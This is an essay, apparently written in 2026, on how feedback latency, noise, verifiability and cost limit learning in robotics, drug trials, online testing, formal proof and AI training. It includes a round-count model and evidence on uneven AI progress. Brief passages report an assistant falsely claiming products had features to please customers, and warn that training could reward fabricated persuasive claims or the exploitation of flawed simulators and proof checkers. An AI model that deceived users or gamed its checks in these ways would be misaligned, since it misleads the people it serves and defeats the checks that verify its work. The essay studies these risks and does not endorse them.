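A *learned world model* predicts what a robot's or car's sensors will record next, using patterns in data instead of equations written by engineers. In February 2026, Waymo introduced one for its driverless taxis, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (Waymo, 2026). It generates camera images and lidar data (distances measured with lasers). Because Genie 3 learned from a huge collection of videos, the model can generate events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Engineers can also replay a real drive and simulate what would have happened if the car had not yielded.

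Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million real miles by then and billions of simulated ones. Simulation is especially valuable for dangerous events that are too rare to practice on the road, but those events also have the least real data for checking the simulator. A simulated flooded street can look convincing even if the simulated tires don't grip as real ones would, and the announcement includes no measurement of how closely simulated driving matches real driving.

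*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin et al., 2025) compared a video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight robot policies. The model ranked the policies accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. Simulation is also a much safer place to find dangerous failures first. The model predicted that a robot told to grab a block quickly would touch a person's hand, and that another told to close a laptop would shut it on a pair of scissors. Both happened when the researchers recreated the scenes with props.

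Other papers also report close matches between simulation and reality. *WorldComposer* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success on three tasks. Predictions in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) differed from real success rates by an average of 2.4 percentage points. *RoboWorld* (2026) came close to reproducing a real-world ranking of eight policies, using 100 hours of computation on a single chip.

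*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies in three established simulators and in 1,115 real trials. The average correlations between simulated and real performance were 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79. In the best simulator, the changes that reduced performance most, such as unfamiliar objects, also reduced it most in reality. Giving the policies a little extra training in that simulator raised the correlation to 0.88, but too much made them memorize fixed movements. A single correlation of 0.79 from five policies has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.99, so the averages are only a rough guide.

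A high correlation also doesn't mean the predicted success rates are accurate. If a simulator halved every success rate, the correlation would still be perfect. Choromanski and colleagues tested policies that were trained on real demonstrations and so had no opportunity to learn the video model's mistakes. A policy trained inside the video model could score well by exploiting those mistakes.

### Soft objects, bodies and markets

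Contact is hard to simulate because a tiny difference in position or friction can decide whether an object slips. Cloth and liquids are harder still because they can change shape in countless ways. Physics programs need a lot of tuning to handle them. Video models don't need explicit equations, but Choromanski and colleagues saw objects appear from nowhere while a gripper was touching something else. Their simulated episodes lasted only eight seconds, and keeping several camera views consistent for a minute or more remained unsolved.

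Engineers at least know which equations apply to a robot arm, but nobody has a complete set for the human body. Researchers can simulate how a drug binds to a protein, but whether it helps a patient depends on many other processes, some of them unknown. A simulator built in the 1980s on the belief that extra heartbeats caused sudden deaths would have predicted a benefit from the drugs that killed patients in CAST. Domain randomization over the strength of that link would have changed the size of the predicted benefit but not its direction, because every simulated world would have left out the same harm.

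Markets are also difficult to simulate because other people react to trades. A program can replay past share prices exactly, but the replay doesn't show how prices would have moved if the program had been trading. If a strategy gains 0.3% per trade on recorded prices and its own orders worsen the price by 0.4%, it loses 0.1% each time. Competitors may then copy the strategy or trade against it, which changes the market again.

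### Language models as simulated people

Since language models learn from human writing, researchers have tried using them in place of human subjects. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a model answer questions as each person would. On a standard social survey, the model matched participants' answers 85% as well as participants matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if a person repeats 80% of their earlier answers, the model gets about 68% right. This scoring is fair because no simulator should have to predict changes that the person couldn't predict either.

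*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4's predictions of 476 effects measured in 70 American survey experiments. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, so the model had not simply memorized the results.

These figures are impressive for models that are now old, and they suggest that simulated people can help researchers decide which survey experiments to run. But answering a survey is much easier to simulate than living under a new tax for five years. People don't always do what they say they would, and their choices affect one another. A campaign that optimized its messages against simulated voters could also end up persuading the model but not real voters.

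### The real feedback a simulator needs

Every simulator eventually needs checking against the real world. Measuring a real success rate near 50% to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 trials, and a useful simulator has to be accurate for more than one task. Choromanski and colleagues note that matching a traditional simulator's images to a real scene can take months of expert work. This effort can be worthwhile when spread over millions of simulated attempts.

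A simulator's match with reality may not last. When OpenAI's researchers retested an older block-turning policy, its average fell from 18.8 consecutive successes to 4.0, presumably because they had since changed the hand and its surroundings. They could discover this in an afternoon of trials. Swift's designers needed even less time, because a drone responds to a command almost at once. But researchers correcting a simulator's predictions of five-year survival on a new kind of drug have to wait five years for the data.

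## How many learning rounds each domain permits

Latency, noise, verifier errors and cost all limit learning, but usually one is the bottleneck and improving the others helps little. A rough calculation can show which one.

### The calculation

Suppose a learner has calendar time T and budget B. A round takes time L, up to P trials fit in each round, and a trial costs c. The learner then has time for T/L rounds, and the number of trials is

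N = min(P × T/L, B/c).

Noise and verifier errors determine how many trials it takes to establish an improvement. For a success rate near 50%, a gain of Δ and a verifier with Youden's index J, the sample-size formula requires a total of about

n = 8/(J²Δ²).

The number of reliable improvements is then at most

min(T/L, N/n).

This model is illustrative and makes strong assumptions. It assumes that each improvement builds on the last, so a round yields at most one, and that L covers the whole cycle, including preparation. It also assumes that trials are independent, the verifier's errors are random, and the environment never changes. Finally, it assumes the learner always has a candidate that is better by Δ. If only one candidate in ten were better, n would be about ten times as large.

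### Inputs for five domains

Suppose each learner has ten years and $1 billion.

*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write formal proofs in Lean. In each round of about 1,050 seconds, the model wrote 1,024 attempts, 64 parallel Lean workers checked them in about 420 seconds, and the trainer updated the model. At an assumed $4 per hour for each of the eight chips, an attempt cost about a cent. Establishing that the success rate has risen from 50% to 52% takes 20,000 attempts.

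For writing judged by people, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical small contract that costs about $500,000 and delivers comparisons in weekly batches for six weeks. A comparison can cost from $1 to over $10, and at $10 the contract buys 50,000, or about 8,300 a week. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) found that a judgment takes just under a minute, so 17 people could finish a week's batch in a day. Most of the wait therefore comes from the delivery schedule.

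The calculation assumes that two raters agree 77% of the time on which of two pieces of writing is better. If their errors are independent, J² = 2a − 1, where a is the probability that they agree, so J is 0.73. Because raters compare the two versions directly, the developer only has to test whether the new version wins more than 50% of the time. Establishing a win rate of 52% this way takes about 9,300 judgments, a quarter as many as comparing two separately measured success rates.

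Sigerson and colleagues cite a survey of 13 organizations in which most online product tests lasted two weeks or less. The calculation assumes a platform with ten million users, all available for every test at almost no cost. Even notable changes have small effects. When YouTube ranked trashy videos lower, for example, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks. For a rate near 50%, a relative change of 0.5% is a quarter of a percentage point, and detecting it takes about 1.3 million users.

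The drug trial is assumed to have 2,000 patients, a five-year outcome and a cost of $50,000 per patient. Adding the 26 months of recruitment and one month of analysis planned for rentosertib brings the round to about 7¼ years. As in the earlier example, a trial of this size can detect a difference in survival of about six percentage points.

Epoch AI estimates that it rarely makes sense for a large AI training run to last longer than about nine months. The most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) projects over a billion dollars per run by 2027. The calculation assumes that each run costs $500 million, that runs happen one at a time, and that results are precise enough for a single new run to establish an improvement.

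| Domain | Time per round | Trials per round | Cost per trial | Trials per improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | 17.5 minutes | 1,024 | $0.01 | 20,000 |
| Writing judged by people | 1 week | 8,300 | $10 | 9,300 |
| Online product tests | 2 weeks | 10 million | Almost nothing | 1.3 million |
| Drug trial | 7¼ years | 2,000 | $50,000 | 2,000 |
| Large AI training run | 9 months | 1 | $500 million | 1 |

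Over ten years and with $1 billion, these inputs give:

| Domain | Complete rounds | Improvements the trials could establish | Improvements possible | Limit that binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | 300,000 | 15,400 | 15,400 | Trials per round |
| Writing judged by people | 520 | 470 | 470 | Trials per round, narrowly |
| Online product tests | 260 | 2,000 | 260 | Rounds |
| Drug trial | 1 | 1 | 1 | Rounds |
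| Large AI training run | 13 | 2 | 2 | Budget |

The number of learning rounds varies enormously between domains, but the improvements also differ in value. One drug that raises survival by six points may be worth more than all 260 improvements to a website.

The figure for formal proof is probably too optimistic. Milikic and colleagues' model improved by 8.6 points on a standard set of problems, from 53.8% to 62.4%, over at least 250 updates, or at least 256,000 attempts. The calculation would allow 12 gains of two points from that many attempts, or 24 points in all. Gains also get harder to find as a model improves.

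The figure for product tests is too low, because many changes to a website don't depend on one another. A company can test a new checkout button and a better search ranking in the same fortnight, even on the same users. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with over ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 tests a year. The limit of 260 applies only when each improvement depends on the one before it.

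### What a tenfold change achieves

The next table shows the number of improvements after changing one input at a time.

| Domain | Original | Ten times the trials per round | Rounds ten times faster | Ten times the budget | A tenth of the trials per improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | 15,400 | 154,000 | 154,000 | 15,400 | 154,000 |
| Writing judged by people | 470 | 520 | 4,700 | 470 | 520 |
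| Online product tests | 260 | 260 | 2,600 | 260 | 260 |
| Drug trial | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Large AI training run | 2 | 2 | 2 | 13 | 2 |

With ten times as many patients, the drug trial would be more sensitive, but it would still be a single round. Researchers could instead use the extra patients to test ten drugs at once. If each drug has a 10% chance of working, testing ten raises the chance of finding at least one that works from 10% to 65%. Extra capacity lets researchers search more widely in each round, but it doesn't give them more rounds in which to build on what they find.

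More capacity helps even less in a problem with many stages. In the 60-room maze, ten times as many attempts per round would reduce the number of rounds from ten to nine. Gao and colleagues proved that a few rounds are nearly enough if a learner only chooses among options it can try from the start. For such problems, the chain of improvements assumed here overstates the importance of rounds.

Faster results don't help the AI developer, who can afford only two training runs, and they can also fail to help when feedback is noisy. Suppose a small company buys one $500,000 contract for 50,000 comparisons that are hard to judge. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators matched the majority of the other raters in only 66.2% of quality comparisons. If that majority were always right, J would be 0.32 and one improvement would take about 48,000 comparisons, nearly the whole contract. If the batches arrived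 ten times as often, the company would have time for 60 rounds instead of six but would still get only one improvement.

So the limit depends on the learner's budget as well as the domain. In writing, the size of the weekly batch is the main limit on feedback for a learner with $1 billion, but money can be the limit for a learner with $500,000.

### When one dimension affects another

The calculation treats its inputs as independent, but changing one often changes another. A longer test, for example, usually gives a less noisy result. Li and Yu (2024), in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*, studied how much less noisy when the same users stay in the test throughout. After d days, the confidence interval is narrower than after one day by a factor of

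√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/d),

where ρ is the correlation between the same user's behavior on different days. (Pupils at one school follow the same formula, with days in place of pupils.)

In 500 YouTube experiments, running for 14 days instead of one narrowed the confidence interval by 58% for crashes but only 24% for the number of daily active users. Later days add little new information about daily active users because people who visit every day keep doing so. The 24% implies that the correlation between days (ρ) is about 0.55, so even an endless test would narrow the interval by only 26%. Fourteen times as many users would narrow it by 73%.

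Data from before a test can reduce how long it needs to run. According to Li and Yu's formulas, adjusting a one-day test for the same users' behavior over the previous two weeks would narrow the confidence interval by about 30%, more than running the test for another 13 days would.

But a short test may measure a different effect from the long-term one. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Pinterest test of notification badges, which raised daily active users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. A one-day test would have measured the novelty effect precisely but missed the decline. Effects can also grow. At the music service Pandora, the effect of showing more ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

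Stricter proof checks take longer. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) compared three programs that decide whether a Lean file proves the intended statement. The fastest took about a second on a typical file, and the others took about 10 and 96 seconds because they recheck much more. On 1,000 real requests, the fastest program never accepted a proof that a stricter one had good reason to reject. However, people can deliberately write files that it wrongly accepts, so the slower checks may be worth the wait if a policy could learn to write such files.

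More parallel work can also increase latency. On a machine with eight processors, Xin and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous checks from eight to 16. The machine still finished 2.09 checks a second, but the typical wait rose from about one second to nearly five. Milikic and colleagues raised throughput by less than 1% when they went from 64 to 96 workers, probably because each batch had to wait for its slowest proofs.

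They found two ways to shorten the wait. One was to give Lean only 13 seconds per proof instead of 60. The other was to use Lean's verdicts for the 43% or so of attempts that it had checked after 90 seconds, and a trained model's predictions for the rest. Both shortened a round from 1,050 to 720 seconds, but the results differed:

| Scoring method | Time per round | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
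| Lean, up to 60 seconds per proof | 1,050 seconds | 62.4% |
| Lean, up to 13 seconds per proof | 720 seconds | 59.8% |
| Lean and predictions combined | 720 seconds | 62.2% |

The predictions were worthwhile here, but they became less reliable as the prover trained. The share of invalid proofs the predictor accepted rose from 17.8% to 28.9%, and with a weaker predictor it reached 99.6%. A calculation based on the predictor's initial error rate would not have accounted for this increase.

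Feedback on writing involves a similar choice. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an AI judgment costs less than a cent, so $1 billion would buy at least a thousand times as many as it would at $10 each. The book describes human judgments as noisy with little bias, and AI judgments as consistent but more biased. The formula for n covers only random errors, so it would overstate the benefit of switching to AI judgments.

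Quick feedback can also be misleading because it comes before the consequences. *RLHS* (2025) compares shopping assistants trained on immediate ratings with ones trained on ratings given after customers had seen some of the consequences. In one example, a customer wanted a product with 8K resolution, and the assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two products had it. A customer may be pleased with such an answer at first and find out that it was false only after the product arrives. Another AI model played the customers in the study, so this is only weak evidence about real ones.

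The length of a training run is itself a choice. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make computation about three times as effective each year and that better chips give 1.35 times as much computation per dollar, or about fourfold progress together. A developer who starts later can use both. For a run of D years that has to finish on a given date, the total achieved is proportional to

D × 4.05^(−D).

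This is largest when D = 1/ln 4.05, or about 0.71 years (8.6 months). If D is longer than that, the developer would do better to start later.

Cost also depends on what the developer wants to learn. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the cost of the largest runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, so $1 billion might soon be too little for even one such run. But the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Matching the performance of a $500 million run two years later would therefore cost about $60 million, even if chips got no cheaper. The same budget thus allows many more experiments a little behind the frontier than at it.

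### Changing environments

If the environment changes, old improvements stop working. A website that gains 26 improvements a year has 260 after ten years, but if each one works for only two years, only about 52 are still useful. More users per test would not raise that number. Latency also matters more in a changing environment, because a result that takes three years to arrive is useless if it stays true for only two.

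Feedback on formal proofs hardly goes out of date, since a valid proof stays valid. Preference data goes out of date faster, because it works best when the answers come from a model closely related to the one in training. If a company isn't ready to use its weekly batches when they arrive, its model may have changed by the time it does.

Long product tests are especially hard to interpret because, as Sigerson and colleagues note, companies often keep updating the new version during the test. The result of a year-long test therefore reflects a sequence of versions, and nobody can tell how much the final one contributed. A proxy learned from old tests can also become outdated as the company tries different kinds of changes.

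### Missing results for actions not taken

Unlike a bandit learner, an investor can look up how the options they didn't choose performed. With K options and T trials, seeing every result reduces the best achievable worst-case regret from about √(KT) to about √(T ln K). With 100 options and 10,000 trials, it falls from about 1,000 points to about 215. Learners can therefore improve at very different rates in two domains with the same latency, noise, verifiability and cost.

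Missing results are more misleading when they are not missing at random. A bank that lends only to people it considers safe has the same problem as the manager who hires only applicants with high test scores. The bank could estimate how many of the others would repay by lending $1,000 each to 200 randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject. If half of them repaid nothing and the rest repaid in full, the bank would lose $100,000 and know the repayment rate among such applicants to within about seven percentage points.

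Online platforms' records have gaps of this kind. Platforms usually stop a test early if the new version is clearly harmful, so they have more long-term evidence about good changes than bad ones. Short tests also miss people who don't visit during the test, and those people may respond differently from regular users.

### When a learner can't start again

Some learners can return to any point and try again from there. The simulated racing drone could start at any gate, and an AI developer can resume training from a saved copy of the model. A central bank can't return to the start of a recession and try a different interest rate.

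Without such resets, a learner gets very little practice at later decisions. In a task like the 60-room maze, a learner that gets each step right 90% of the time reaches the last step in only about one attempt in 500. If each attempt costs $10, each observation of that step costs about $5,000, compared with $10 or less with resets. Huang and colleagues give the example of Breakout, a video game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. A beginner who always starts with a full wall gets no practice with a nearly empty one.

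## Whether the four dimensions predict where AI has improved

If feedback limits learning, AI should have improved fastest where results arrive quickly, vary little by chance, are easy to check and cost little. In the ten-year calculation, there was time for 15,400 improvements in formal proof and one in a drug trial, so AI should be much further ahead in mathematics than in medicine. Karpathy makes a similar prediction based on verifiability. He expects AI to improve rapidly on tasks it can practice, possibly surpassing the best human experts, while progress on other tasks depends on imitation or on skills that happen to carry over.

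Under a strict version of the prediction, AI improves at a task only through feedback on that task. Under a looser version, AI can also improve in other ways, but more slowly.

### Mathematics and software

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the prime numbers fall (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take more than six months, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

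The framework predicts AI's progress in formal proof, since feedback on proofs is excellent on all four dimensions. But proof checkers existed for decades before AI could prove much of interest with them, so good feedback alone can't explain when AI starts improving quickly in a field. Models first had to become good enough at mathematics for some of their attempts to pass.

The check on a finished proof is also separate from the feedback that trained the model. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. That left about 400 papers for people to check. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) attributes the withdrawals to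 a sign error. We can't infer how the model learned from the 45% figure, because a model can practice on problems with answer keys and later write a correct proof that nobody has translated into Lean.

Software also fits the prediction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. Such a translation is unusually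 easy to check, because the new program's behavior can be compared with the old one's.

Within software, though, the pattern is less consistent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish real research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that these estimates range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If success depended only on verifiability, writing code should be near the top. This kind of code may be harder to check than it seems, because it has to stay fast and reliable on many machines at once, or the tasks themselves may be harder.

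*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* searched METR's transcripts for task properties that would explain where agents are strong, and found little support for any of its hypotheses. It attributes this mostly to the limits of its method and data. The result is therefore weak evidence against the framework, but it suggests that a few simple labels won't explain most of the unevenness in agents' abilities.

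### Tasks that are hard to score

Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. In one such task, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models design new tests of AI and METR's researchers grade the designs. A year earlier, the models' work was "clearly below the bar". Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", but the staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful.

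These findings are compatible. Counting only useful designs would have shown no progress. The gain counts against the strict version of the prediction, but less than it seems to, because designing a test of AI includes writing code. A computer can check that code, though not the decision about what is worth measuring.

Models still fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Before Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on a set of rated conceptual arguments and on a contest to train a small language model quickly. Results in the contest can be timed, but scores for the arguments can only be compared with other people's ratings.

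Models can also improve steadily long before their work is useful. A researcher asked 12 models, released over three years, to reproduce a 2018 experiment in which two programs argue about which digit an image shows and a judge sees only six of its pixels. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, while all three by GPT-5.6 succeeded. But the number of requirements the attempts met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5.

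The task is mostly programming, so training on checkable code probably explains much of this progress. The list of requirements also made it possible to give partial credit on a vague task. Such a list would have been nearly useless for training the earliest models, because their attempts were all so bad that they would have scored almost the same. How verifiable a task seems therefore depends partly on the learner's current ability. However, this is one task with three attempts per model, and other research may not divide into requirements so neatly.

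Models do worse on real work than their benchmark scores suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of benchmark scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks that favor work a program can score. That is probably part of the reason, but real assignments are also messier in other ways, and some may be impossible.

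Performance can be low and still improve quickly. Between March and October, the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. They did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. On METR's trend, it would have nearly quadrupled. At an 80% success rate, Naam finds that task length grew much more slowly than the benchmark extrapolations, so agents may be gaining the ability to do long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable.

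### Persuasion without practice

Persuasion looks like a clear counterexample, because there is no answer key for a convincing argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people tried to change participants' views on policy in text conversations. The models shifted opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, including four world champions. The AI still beat the debaters by 4.1 points in a later round, after they had practiced against it and studied what it would have said in their place.

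Hackenburg and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to provide information, because this had been the best strategy in earlier experiments. So feedback about persuasion had reached the system through the people who chose the prompt, even without any training on persuasion.

Most of the models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A model can learn facts and fluent writing from pretraining, without practicing on anyone.

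Persuasion also has better feedback than it first appears. A participant rates a statement, talks for about 14 minutes and rates it again. This feedback is quick, cheap and easy to record, though noisy. Finding out whether the change lasts takes longer. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a median of ten months, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

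Charitable giving showed the same pattern. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

A company that trained a model on immediate changes of opinion would therefore be using a risky surrogate. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so training might well reward a model for making things up.

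### How far skills carry over

Progress on hard-to-check tasks may also come from skills learned on checkable ones. A model that learns to test its guesses and look for its own mistakes in mathematics might do the same when it reviews a research proposal.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other domains. The training method may be the reason, based on a controlled experiment in which the team trained versions of one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning produced a model that generalized well, whereas imitating worked solutions often made a model forget general abilities. But most of the tests outside mathematics also had answer keys, so the experiment provides little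 evidence about tasks that depend on taste.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to answering that question because it reports the model's test scores after each stage of training. One stage used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with automatic checks. The final stage added rewards from a model of people's preferences. The table shows scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, and on two tests in which an AI judge compares open-ended answers.

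| Point in training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stage with automatic checks | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After it | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Before the final stage | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| After it | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Automatic checks raised the mathematics score by 15 points, but slightly raised one open-ended test score and slightly lowered the other. Preference rewards came with gains of about 25 and 17 points on those two tests. Transfer from automatically checked tasks to open-ended ones therefore looks weak compared with direct feedback, even when that feedback is subjective. However, the training stages ran one after another and differed in more than the reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect. An AI judge may also favor the kind of answer that training on another AI model's scores encourages.

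A better experiment would train two copies of one model with the same amount of extra computation, one on checkable problems and the other on ordinary text. Experts would then compare the copies' essays and research plans without knowing which copy wrote them. Training a third copy on preferences would show how much faster direct feedback works.

### Where the laboratories spend their effort

Mathematics and code may also be ahead because AI companies have worked hardest on them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability. On those three, models that reason at length before answering improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. All three focus heavily on mathematics and programming, which companies had explicitly targeted.

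The fourth measure, WeirdML, tests whether a model can write working machine-learning code in five attempts without outside tools. A program scores the result, so the feedback is about as checkable as in the other three measures. Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate, however, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions. The data include only about a year of models from before the change, so the analysis could have missed a modest acceleration. WeirdML is still a useful case because it has good feedback without the same investment.

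Differences in spending alone can create a large gap in progress. If a company spends ten times as much on code as on legal work, and progress grows with the square root of spending, its AI will improve about three times as fast at code even if the feedback is equally good. But companies put money into code partly because it is easy to check, so verifiability does cause faster progress, by attracting investment. A company that spent as much on legal work could close some of the gap.

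Demand also matters. Programmers build AI systems and use them all day, so companies would have good reason to improve their models' coding even if code were harder to check. Separating these causes would require comparing domains with similar feedback but very different budgets, or studying a domain that suddenly gained a good verifier while its budget stayed the same.

Progress on hard-to-check tasks is also harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish. On a test the size of *TASTE*, which has 92 pairs of proposals, a real gain of ten percentage points between two models would usually go undetected, so flat scores are weak evidence that models have stopped improving.

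### What has to be learned by trial

Slow feedback limits only what a learner has to find out by trial in the domain itself. A model can learn from published medical results in an afternoon, even those that took researchers years to obtain, but it can't look up whether a new drug will keep patients alive for five years.

Suppose slow trials take up a share s of the time that progress in a field requires, and AI makes everything else k times as fast. Overall progress then speeds up by a factor of

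1/(s + (1 − s)/k).

If AI makes all but a share s of the work 100 times as fast, progress speeds up about 50-fold when s is 1%, ninefold when it is 10%, but only twofold when it is 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor's speed-limit argument is therefore mostly a claim that s is large for much of the work that matters.

People who think s is usually small can point to persuasion, where general models beat champions who had prepared for weeks, and to steady gains in research work that nobody knows how to score well. But even a model that reasons brilliantly may have to learn an organization's unwritten knowledge on the job. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the models' weakness on METR's open-ended tasks. That weakness doesn't settle whether s is usually small, because better general reasoning might remove it without slow trials.

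The share can also change. A model that chooses better experiments needs fewer, which lowers s, and a reliable surrogate shortens the rest. How much this helps depends on the goal. A developer who wants a chatbot to change minds by the end of a conversation could run many learning rounds a day, but one who wants the change to last ten months could run only 12 in ten years, unless a measurement on the first day predicts which changes will last.
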